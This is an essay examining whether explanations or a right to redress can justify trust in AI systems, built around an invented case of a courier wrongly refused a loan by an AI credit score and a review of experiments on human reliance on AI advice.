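# Recourse or Transparency: What Can Justify Trust in AI?

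## When is trust in an AI system warranted?

Trust in artificial intelligence is people's willingness to depend on AI systems when a failure would harm them. Few of these people can follow how the systems work, which raises the question of what could justify their trust. One answer is transparency, which would let people see how a system works, or at least why it gave a particular result. A rival answer is recourse, meaning that someone with power over the organisation behind the system will hear complaints and put failures right.

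An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A self-employed courier applies to her bank for a €12,000 loan to replace her van. The bank buys credit scores from an outside firm, whose AI model rates how likely each applicant is to repay. She scores 540, and the bank lends only to applicants who score at least 600. The loan officer sees only the score, and the bank's letter tells the courier only that she did not meet its lending criteria. The score is wrong because the firm's records attribute to her an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name, but nobody involved knows this.

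The firm that made the model and the bank that used it to score her are both providers, meaning organisations that others can hold to account for the system. It is not obvious which of them she should complain to.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

To trust something is to be willing to depend on it when one stands to lose if it fails. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the question of trust does not arise when a person sees no risk. Credit scoring is one of their examples. A loan officer who relies on a wrong score may lend to someone who defaults, and an applicant with a wrong score may be denied a loan she deserves or charged too much for it.

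They also hold that people always trust a system to do some particular thing, which they call a contract, even if nobody has signed anything. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. In the loan case, the bank needs scores that separate good risks from bad over thousands of loans, while the courier needs a score that reflects her own history. A model can therefore keep the bank's contract for years without keeping hers.

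Trust is most often confused with reliance. Automation researchers use "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour of acting on an output, and Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies this usage to lawyers who draft with AI. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a loan officer may have little confidence in an AI system's scores but follow them because the bank's rules require it.

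Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat trust as reliance plus something more. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey proposals for what that is, including goodwill, commitment and responsibility. The difference shows in how we can be betrayed by a friend who gives away a secret but only disappointed by a lamp that fails to light. Some philosophers conclude that trusting AI is a category mistake because software has no goodwill. Much of this dispute is about how to define "trust", and "willingness to depend" is good enough for most purposes. The dispute is more than verbal, though, if trust requires that someone be responsible, because that must be a person or an organisation, and inspecting the software won't identify them.

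A system is trustworthy to the extent that it, or the people behind it, will actually do what others depend on them to do. People can trust something that is not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi cite the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification and whose patients very likely thought she was competent.

Trust in a system is warranted if it exists because the system is trustworthy and would fall if it were not. To test for this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, making the model worse or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again. The change shows how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose the loan officer trusts the scores because the software looks polished. His trust will often turn out well, because firms with big budgets tend to have both good models and polished software.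 But if the model got worse and the software looked the same, he would trust the scores just as much, so his trust is unwarranted even when a score is right.

Their test covers only the AI model. They class trust in the developer as trust between people, and they think it is ill-defined whether such trust is warranted, because a person can be able and willing to keep a promise and still fail through bad luck. That seems too strict for organisations. A bank that corrects its errors does so through staff, rules and the threat of legal action. Customers' trust in the bank is warranted if it would collapse without these, but not if customers would carry on out of habit or because they like the advertising. The evidence will be less clear than for a model, but the test still makes sense.

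### Calibration in numbers

Warrant concerns why people trust a system, while calibration is the match between how much they depend on it and how often it is right. According to Williams, measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two groups of people decide whether to accept each one. Group A accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. Group B also accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones.

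| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 | 18 | 8 |
| Group B | 72 | 6 | 8 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and group A does it three times as often as group B. Of the 90 answers that group A accepts, 72 are right. That is 80%, the same share as in the whole set, so its members' judgement did not help them pick out right answers. It may even have made their results worse. If everyone who rejects a wrong answer goes on to find the right one, and everyone who rejects a right answer ends up wrong, group A finishes with 26 mistakes and group B with 14, while a person who accepted everything would have made 20.

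The overall acceptance rate can hide whether people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, people who accept 80 at random will match its accuracy but still accept about 16 of its 20 errors. A single figure for how much people trust the system is therefore of little use without the rates at which they accept correct and incorrect answers.

Calibration also requires that somebody know the right answers. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no known right answer. Their example is a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter, but finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and slips and injures her head. The objection applies partly to lending, because a bank learns which of its borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have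 repaid. Unless someone checks the courier's file, no error rate will include her refusal.

### The officer and the courier

So far, "people" has meant both the loan officer and the courier, who are in very different positions. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) distinguish users, who knowingly work with a system, from subjects, who are affected by its outputs, and from controllers, who develop, buy, monitor or regulate it. The literature they reviewed is mostly about users.

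The officer can compare scores with later repayments, and perhaps override a score that looks odd. The courier can do neither, and she did not choose the model. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) describes the general public as "subject to AI", and the phrase fits her. She can show trust only in smaller ways, such as applying to this bank, or accepting the refusal as probably fair instead of disputing it. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on facts that she, unlike the officer, has almost no way to check.

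### Three grounds for trust

Understanding how the model reached the score could give either of them reason to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues call this intrinsic trust. The person has to grasp how the model really reasoned, and that reasoning has to match her prior beliefs about what good reasoning on the question looks like. A layperson who reads a small, simple model for a specialist task gains no trust from it, because she has no view of how experts ought to do the task. The courier knows about herself, if not about credit, so she would spot the stranger's debt in seconds.

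Another ground for trust is a tested record. People then trust the evaluation, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The closest philosophical view is computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed this view for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning.

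Durán treats reliability as a tendency, not a count of past successes. The evidence for it includes technical testing, the algorithm's fit with established science, and its acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and replication. His example of why past successes are not enough is a 2016 neural network that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. He counts the network as unreliable whatever its score, because facial traits give no scientific ground for calling someone a criminal.

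Reliability is a property of a system's outputs as a whole, which is a problem for someone in the courier's position. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with a cancer-diagnosis system that wrongly tells a single patient he is healthy but is still reliable by the definition. A good record gives the courier a reason to expect a correct score, but it doesn't help her if her score is wrong.

The remaining basis for trust is institutions that are accountable for failures. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the profession, the hospital and the law behind both, and that confidence in a pilot depends on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. Airline passengers don't follow the pilot's reasoning and usually don't know the pilot's record. For the courier, the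 equivalent would be good reason to believe that someone with authority over the bank or the scoring firm will make them fix her score if it is wrong.

Trust in an AI system need not rest on recourse or transparency alone. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes computer scientist Michael Winikoff's proposal that trust in autonomous systems requires a social framework for recourse, an ability to explain decisions that turn out badly for the user, and checks that key behaviour holds. But researchers have not given these equal attention. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 329 papers and classed 53 under explainability, transparency and interpretability, and 5 under accountability.

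### Kinds of transparency

Transparency is information about an AI system, and quite different things go by the name:

- Notice that an AI system is in use. The bank's letter did not give the courier even this.
- Reasons for one output. An explanation, in the sense used from here on, is a statement of this kind that accompanies the output.
- Documents for experts, such as test results, descriptions of the training data and known limits, which auditors, regulators or the bank's own staff could read.
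- Inner workings: the code, the values the model learned in training, and what they do when it runs.

According to *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), the requirements of the European Union's AI Act include traceability and explainability. The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and that deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) be told what the system can and cannot do.

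Explanations need some caution because they often come from a separate program that probes the model from outside. Durán and Pozzi describe a report from one such program about a 23-year-old whom a model classed as low-income despite $14,000 in capital gains. The report traced the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and ruled out his country of origin. This is valuable if it is accurate, but someone then needs a reason to trust the program that wrote the report, and using another program to explain that one raises the same problem again.

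*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that designers should build structured, inspectable reasoning into the system from the start, since a summary after the fact cannot substitute for it. Complete access to today's large neural networks is not possible in any case. Durán and Pozzi point out that no person or group could stop one at a given moment and claim full knowledge of its state.

### Steps of recourse

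Recourse is a harmed person's ability to have a complaint decided, and put right, by someone with power over the provider. A body or body of law that offers this is a recourse institution; examples are an ombudsman, a court or an appeal panel. For the courier it would take five steps:

1. She learns of the harm. She already knows that the bank refused her; she also has to find out that something may have gone wrong.
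2. She complains, to a body that will accept the complaint and at a cost she can bear.
3. Someone hears her, which means weighing her evidence and being able to demand the provider's.
4. She gets a remedy: a changed decision, a repair, money or an apology.
5. The provider corrects the fault, so that the stranger's debt does not follow her to the next lender and the same mix-up does not catch other people.

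A process can have some of these steps and lack others. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) uses the example of a grandmother renewing her passport, and lists a practical way to challenge a rejection separately from a practical way to get it corrected. An office could hear people's objections without ever correcting its mistakes.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. A regulator could do all of this to the bank without the courier getting her van, so accountability does not guarantee recourse. Recourse in this sense also differs from "algorithmic recourse", a technical term for the changes a person could make to get a different output from the same model. For the courier, that would amount to advice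 on how to raise a false score.

### The case for each side

The argument for transparency is that people can't contest a fault unless they can see it. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an AI system is hard to audit, improve or justify without explainability. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds the moral claim that fair procedure entitles people to learn the main reasons for decisions about them. But it calls disputes and remedies the toughest tests, because real systems will still make mistakes.

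Defenders of recourse can start from that concession. Most people will never be able to judge a scoring model, and only experiments can show whether explanations help them tell its good outputs from its bad ones. But they need no technical knowledge to ask whether a wrongly refused customer eventually got her loan, and whether the mistake cost the provider enough to make it more careful.

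## Do explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

If understanding is what justifies trust in AI, people who see an explanation should accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Researchers have tested this on several thousand people since 2018. In most of the experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Explanations sometimes helped people catch mistakes, mainly when they contained something people could easily check.

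### How researchers measure it

In most recent experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer with or without an explanation, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people choose when to follow AI advice, and 20 of them used some version of this procedure.

The first answer matters because it reveals what the AI changed. Suppose a loan officer accepts a correct prediction that an applicant will repay. He may have seen that the prediction was sound, or he may have thought so already, and his final decision looks the same either way. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 to count only the cases in which the person and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right. They defined two rates:

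- Relative AI reliance is how often people rightly switch. Of the cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, it is the share in which the person moves to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people rightly hold firm. Of the cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, it is the share in which the person keeps the original answer.

For example, a bank might test its officers on 100 old loans by asking them which borrowers repaid. At first the officers and the AI are both right on 50 loans and both wrong on 10. On 30 loans only the AI is right, and on the other 10 only the officers are. The officers take the test once without explanations and once with explanations on a similar set of loans.

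| | Rightly switch | Rightly hold firm | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 75 of 100 |
| With explanations | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 78 of 100 |

With explanations, the officers become more willing to switch to the AI's answer, but no better at judging whether it is right. They now follow the AI in 80% of the disagreements where it is right, up from 60%, and in 60% of those where it is wrong, up from 30%. Their accuracy still rises by three points because the AI is right in three quarters of the disagreements, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that explanations help its officers judge. If the AI had been right in only half of the 40 disagreements, the same rates would have given 26 correct answers without explanations and 24 with them.

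### Experiments before 2025

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest early projects, tested whether seeing a model's inner workings helps people. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight it gave to each feature of an apartment, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

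People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow the model more closely when that would have improved their estimates. The test ended with two odd apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who saw the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who saw only the model's price.

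The researchers suspected information overload, and their later experiments fit this explanation. When they added a note marking the odd apartments as unusual, the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. When people made their own estimate before they saw the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

Other early studies seemed to show that explanations work. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people it advised. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their score.

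Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the model, and others gave reasons for an answer in prose. The comparison group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

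On every task, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly add to this gain. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A version that also explained the runner-up answer when the AI was unsure did no better.

Schemmer's two rates show this trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples increased how often people correctly switched to the AI's answer by between 0.3% and 32.9%, compared with explanations that only listed important features. But they reduced how often people correctly kept their own answer by between 1.0% and 24.6%, compared with no explanation. These ranges are so wide that the experiment gives better evidence for the direction of the effects than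 for their size. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of many studies that found no significant difference between people's performance with and without explanations.

### Explanations from language models

Many older AI explanations were highlighted words or lists of influential features. Language models such as ChatGPT's write fluent prose explanations for nearly every answer. These explanations give reasons to think the answer is correct, but do not necessarily describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that many, especially those who knew little about language models, believed its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers.

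In their main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. The responses differed in whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. Participants answered each question only once, with Theta's response in view, so the experiment measured how often they agreed with Theta.

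| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, however, and the researchers warn that bad links might do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

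Which kind of response is best depends on how often the AI is right. With half of Theta's answers wrong, people scored about 53% with sources alone, 48% with an explanation alone and 45% with neither. If people agreed with a better AI's right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would score higher with explanations than with sources once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time, though they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

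Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures that put the share at about half (about 213 million of 430 million). People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

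*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, reports similar results for two forms of AI advice. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points with one form and 3.8 with the other. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made people more inclined to follow the advice, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

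*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains both the best result for explanations and a null result. The null result comes from the first study, in which 27 master's students did visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could revise their choice each time. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose when they saw the explanation. With only 27 students, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

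In a later study, 80 students each answered ten LSAT logic questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, more than the AI's own 60%. With explanations, students agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5% without them, and gave the correct answer in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 27.5%.

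Explanations helped with logic questions but not with puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because people can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but must translate it before applying it to a picture. This is plausible, but the studies also used different AI models, so it is hard to isolate the cause. Each group in the logic study had only 20 students. Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on LSAT questions, perhaps because their explanations were worse. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from that project, and students who saw them got only 55.5% right.

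### Fluency

One reason explanations mislead people is that a wrong answer can come with a good-looking explanation. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each of Theta's responses justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. People who see no difference in the quality of explanations can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

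Length has a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people explanations of different lengths. Longer ones made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a person writes a detailed, clear argument, that is some evidence that they know the subject, so it is reasonable to be swayed by it. It is much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model, which writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

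The form of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which students at a Portuguese university would drop out, and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI with 73% accuracy. Some participants saw no explanation. The others were shown which facts about the student had mattered most, in a bar chart, a written paragraph or a table with highlighting.

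When the AI contradicted people's first answer, the odds that they switched were 6.5 times as high with the paragraph as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect. The paragraph was especially persuasive to people with no previous experience with AI. They switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

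### The cost of checking

Many people also don't read explanations closely. For one question, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside the explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it didn't follow it. This was the easiest question in the set, and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer as when it didn't.

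This could be sensible behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they expect to gain from it. They will check an AI's draft of an email to their boss more carefully than its judgement of a tweet's mood. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues applied this idea to explanations, arguing that they reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answers easier to check.

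Suppose the loan officer's AI is wrong about one loan in five, and a careful check reveals half of its mistakes. Checking then prevents a mistake on one loan in ten. If each mistake makes 30 minutes of extra work for the officer, checking saves him time on average only if it takes less than three minutes per loan.

A good explanation can change this calculation by making the check faster or by exposing more of the mistakes. One that restates the AI's conclusion in persuasive language does neither, and it may convince the officer that mistakes are rarer than they are, so that he checks less.

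This implies that better AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the AI were wrong about only one loan in 50, the officer would gain from a check only if it took less than 18 seconds. He would be right to accept nearly every answer unchecked, and the few remaining mistakes would reach the applicants. The 30 minutes also counts only his own loss. The applicant may lose far more from a wrong refusal, but this gives the officer a reason to check only if he cares about her loss or has to answer for it.

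### Explanations that people can check

Most explanations that helped people catch mistakes gave them something to compare with what they already had in front of them. The contradictory population figures and the sources both did this. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. More careful people may click more, which could explain part of this gap. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, though each saw four responses with links.

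Skilled people who want to win seem to do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. They kept their own correct answers 98.0% of the time and adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with those from other studies, because in about half of the cases the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs.

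When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often. Players could compare a cited clue with the question with almost no effort. But the researchers did not vary the explanations at random, and AI systems may have written better explanations for easier questions, so the citations may not have caused the improvement.

Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation were associated with correct answers and which with the players' choices. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best signs that the AI was right. The players relied more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked high for both. Even so, teams cited explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of their decisions to revise an answer. They mostly relied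 on whether the AI systems agreed with each other, or on their own knowledge.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates an AI's explanations from the evidence behind them. People who used the explanations more in their decisions said they relied more on the AI, while those who used the evidence more said they relied on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubt an AI may be more likely to look for the evidence.

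Koch mentions that explanations can also help when they make it easy to see how the model's reasoning differs from the person's own. Some methods work without explanations. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing" among the methods with good results. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves, for instance by answering before they see the AI's answer. The review lists explanations based on examples or important features as having no effect.

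### Telling people about a system's limits

Another approach is to warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, some of them cancerous. Participants first received one of five briefings. The fullest showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. The researchers then compared people's trust ratings with how well the AI had done on the cases they saw.

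The fullest briefing made some difference compared with the most basic one, but only on three of the researchers' six measures of the AI's performance. People's trust did not come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, while the briefings accounted for only about 3% more.

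Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice how well an AI performs, but people may instead give an AI roughly the same rating however well it does. Their ratings would then be close to its performance in some sets of cases and far off in others, making the set seem to matter a great deal. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which fits this explanation. The study measured only ratings, so we don't know whether the warnings would have changed what anyone did about a worrying mole.

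### What to conclude about explanations

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should give up on explaining opaque systems to users, because explanations made after the fact are a poor basis for trust. A simpler model that explains a complex one must differ from it, or the complex model would not have been opaque. So either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows whether it is faithful. The researchers propose that qualified experts test and certify what AI systems produce, and that users rely on those tests.

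The experiments largely support this view. The students in the logic study did far better with explanations, and they didn't need to know whether these were faithful to the model's workings, because they only had to judge whether the argument held up. This suggests that explanations can justify relying on an answer when the user can check the argument. In the many cases where users can't, it seems right that they have to depend on someone else's checks.

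These results may not hold outside the laboratory, because most of the tasks were short and online, and the participants had little at stake. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI. A loan officer who does the same work for years might learn which explanations to distrust, or might stop reading them.

Most participants also never found out whether they had been right, which makes it hard to learn when to trust a system. The trivia players did see how their AI teammates performed, and they improved. When the AI systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

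The AI systems were also weaker than current ones. Kim and colleagues prepared their responses in 2024, and Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for some of their puzzles. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. We can't tell from these experiments whether the newer models' explanations would help people spot those mistakes or make it harder.

Finally, all of the participants in these experiments were users, who received the AI's advice and made the decision themselves. The courier would need to spot a mistake in a decision that someone else had already made about her. She might do better than the participants, because she would see at once that the debt was a stranger's, but none of these experiments measured how well people spot mistakes in decisions about themselves.

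## Why would a right to redress give anyone reason to trust?

Long before AI, people depended on strangers whose work they couldn't check. Sociologists explain this largely by institutions, such as courts and licensing boards, that give the strangers reason to behave well. A right to redress would have to work in much the same way. Whether it gives the courier good reason to trust the bank's scores depends on what it makes the bank and the scoring firm do, which depends largely on how often people who suffer harm actually get paid.

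### Trust in strangers

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes trust from confidence. People have confidence when they expect things to go well without considering any alternative, as when they assume that passing cars won't swerve off the road. They trust when they take a risk that they could have avoided, for example by buying a used car or hiring a babysitter. If the babysitter does a bad job, the parents regret their choice.

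The courier never chose the scoring firm, so in Luhmann's terms she can only have confidence in it, while the bank, which could have bought scores elsewhere, trusts it. "Willingness to depend" covers both attitudes, but only the bank can punish a bad firm by leaving, so something else has to make the firm handle the courier's file carefully.

Susan Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) describes how people protect themselves when they hand money or a task to someone else. They can deal only with people they know, or write a contract, but neither works well with large, distant organisations. Many people who hire a mechanic don't know which parts need replacing, so they can't write a contract that specifies the right repair or tell afterwards whether the mechanic kept to it. In such cases people rely on what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, who set rules for the organisations,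 license and inspect them, punish abuses, or insure against them.

Shapiro builds partly on Lynne Zucker, who studied how trust based on repeated personal dealings declined in nineteenth- and early twentieth-century America, as immigration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms led more people to trade with strangers. Credit-reporting agencies are among the guardians Shapiro describes. A bank that doesn't know an applicant buys a report on her. So the firm that scored the courier is a guardian, meant to help the bank trust strangers, and it has failed without the bank noticing.

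### Public trust without public explanations

Knowles and Richards apply this tradition to AI. They start from a common model in which a person forms a belief about how trustworthy a system is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public get stuck at every stage. They lack the expertise to assess an AI system and often don't know they are dealing with one. They can't weigh risks they don't understand. They also rarely get to accept or refuse the system, because the bank has already adopted it, so their distrust puts little pressure on companies to improve.

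Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust or distrust AI only as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules and enforcement that AI companies work under. In their account, which draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, an institution needs symbols that people recognize, like a doctor's white coat, norms that it visibly enforces, and people with the power to enforce them. Outsiders judge it mainly at its "access points", through the conduct of the people who represent it. In 2021 Knowles and Richards found AI underdeveloped in all these respects, with plenty of ethical principles but few visible penalties for breaking them.

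On this view, people distrust AI because they don't see anyone making sure it is safe, and teaching them how it works won't help. Explanations of a system's inner workings have "no direct role" in public trust. They may even erode it, because explaining a model to the public implies that people need to understand it to decide which systems to trust or to challenge the results. Knowles and Richards think the institution should do those jobs. If the bank sent the courier a diagram of its scoring model, she might reasonably wonder whether anyone else was checking it.

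They do argue that a system should have no part in making decisions unless someone can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches them. They want companies to document their systems for outside auditors, who would have the authority to act on what they find and whose rulings would build up into something like case law. The public could still challenge AI systems, and lawsuits would help develop the norms, but trust would rest mainly on the auditors. The argument therefore supports relying on institutions over explanations, but it doesn't show that a right to complain is the part that matters. The argument is also theoretical, and the experiments on explanations can't settle it because they tested users, not people subject to a decision.

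Others have reached similar conclusions. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) compares AI to vaccines, which people accept without knowing any biochemistry because they trust the public health system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, warns that publishing information without giving people the means to act on it shifts the work of holding officials to account onto the public.

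*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) sets out the opposing view, that explanations give people the information they need to use redress mechanisms. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of transparency. The courier needs to know that the model counted a debt of, say, €3,000 that she never owed, but she doesn't need to know how it weighs debts.

Her case also shows why auditors can't catch every error. The fault is in her file, so the model that refused her may be excellent, and an auditor who tested it would pass it. An auditor who checked 100 of 10,000 files at random would have a 1% chance of opening hers. She would recognize the mistake as soon as she saw it, and could report it if she had somewhere to take it.

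### Deterrence

The main reason to expect a right to redress to make providers more trustworthy is that it makes their failures expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs c and prevents expected harm D. Counting everyone's interests, it is worth having if c is less than D. But a provider that cares only about its own costs compares c with what it would otherwise have to pay. If a harm ends with the provider paying for it only with probability p, the safeguard saves the provider p × D, and the provider will buy it only if

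c < p × D, or in other words p > c / D.

Suppose a British lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a year and wrongly refuses 3% of applicants, each of whom loses £500. A better check on the data would cut wrongful refusals to 1%, or 200 fewer a year, so D is £100,000. If the check costs £30,000, it is worth having, but the lender will buy it only if p is above 0.3.

| Payment probability (p) | Lender's yearly cost without the check | Lender's yearly cost with the check |
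|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| 0.3 | £45,000 | £45,000 |
| 0.5 | £75,000 | £55,000 |
| 1 | £150,000 | £80,000 |

The table includes compensation and the cost of the check. At p = 0.1, skipping the check saves the lender £20,000 a year and costs its applicants £90,000, even after compensation.

A payment probability of 0.3 is harder to reach than it sounds, because payment comes only after several steps. If half of the people wrongly refused find out that something went wrong, half of those complain, and half of the complaints end in payment, p is only 0.125. For p to reach 0.3, three equally likely steps would each have to succeed about 67% of the time. The real figures vary widely between schemes.

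Larger payments can make up for a low p. With p at 0.125, the lender would buy the check if it had to pay 2.4 times the loss, or £1,200, on each successful complaint. A lender also loses good customers when it wrongly refuses people, and it pays staff to handle complaints even when they fail. These costs lower the p needed to make the check worthwhile. But a provider without the money to pay stands to lose less than the formula implies.

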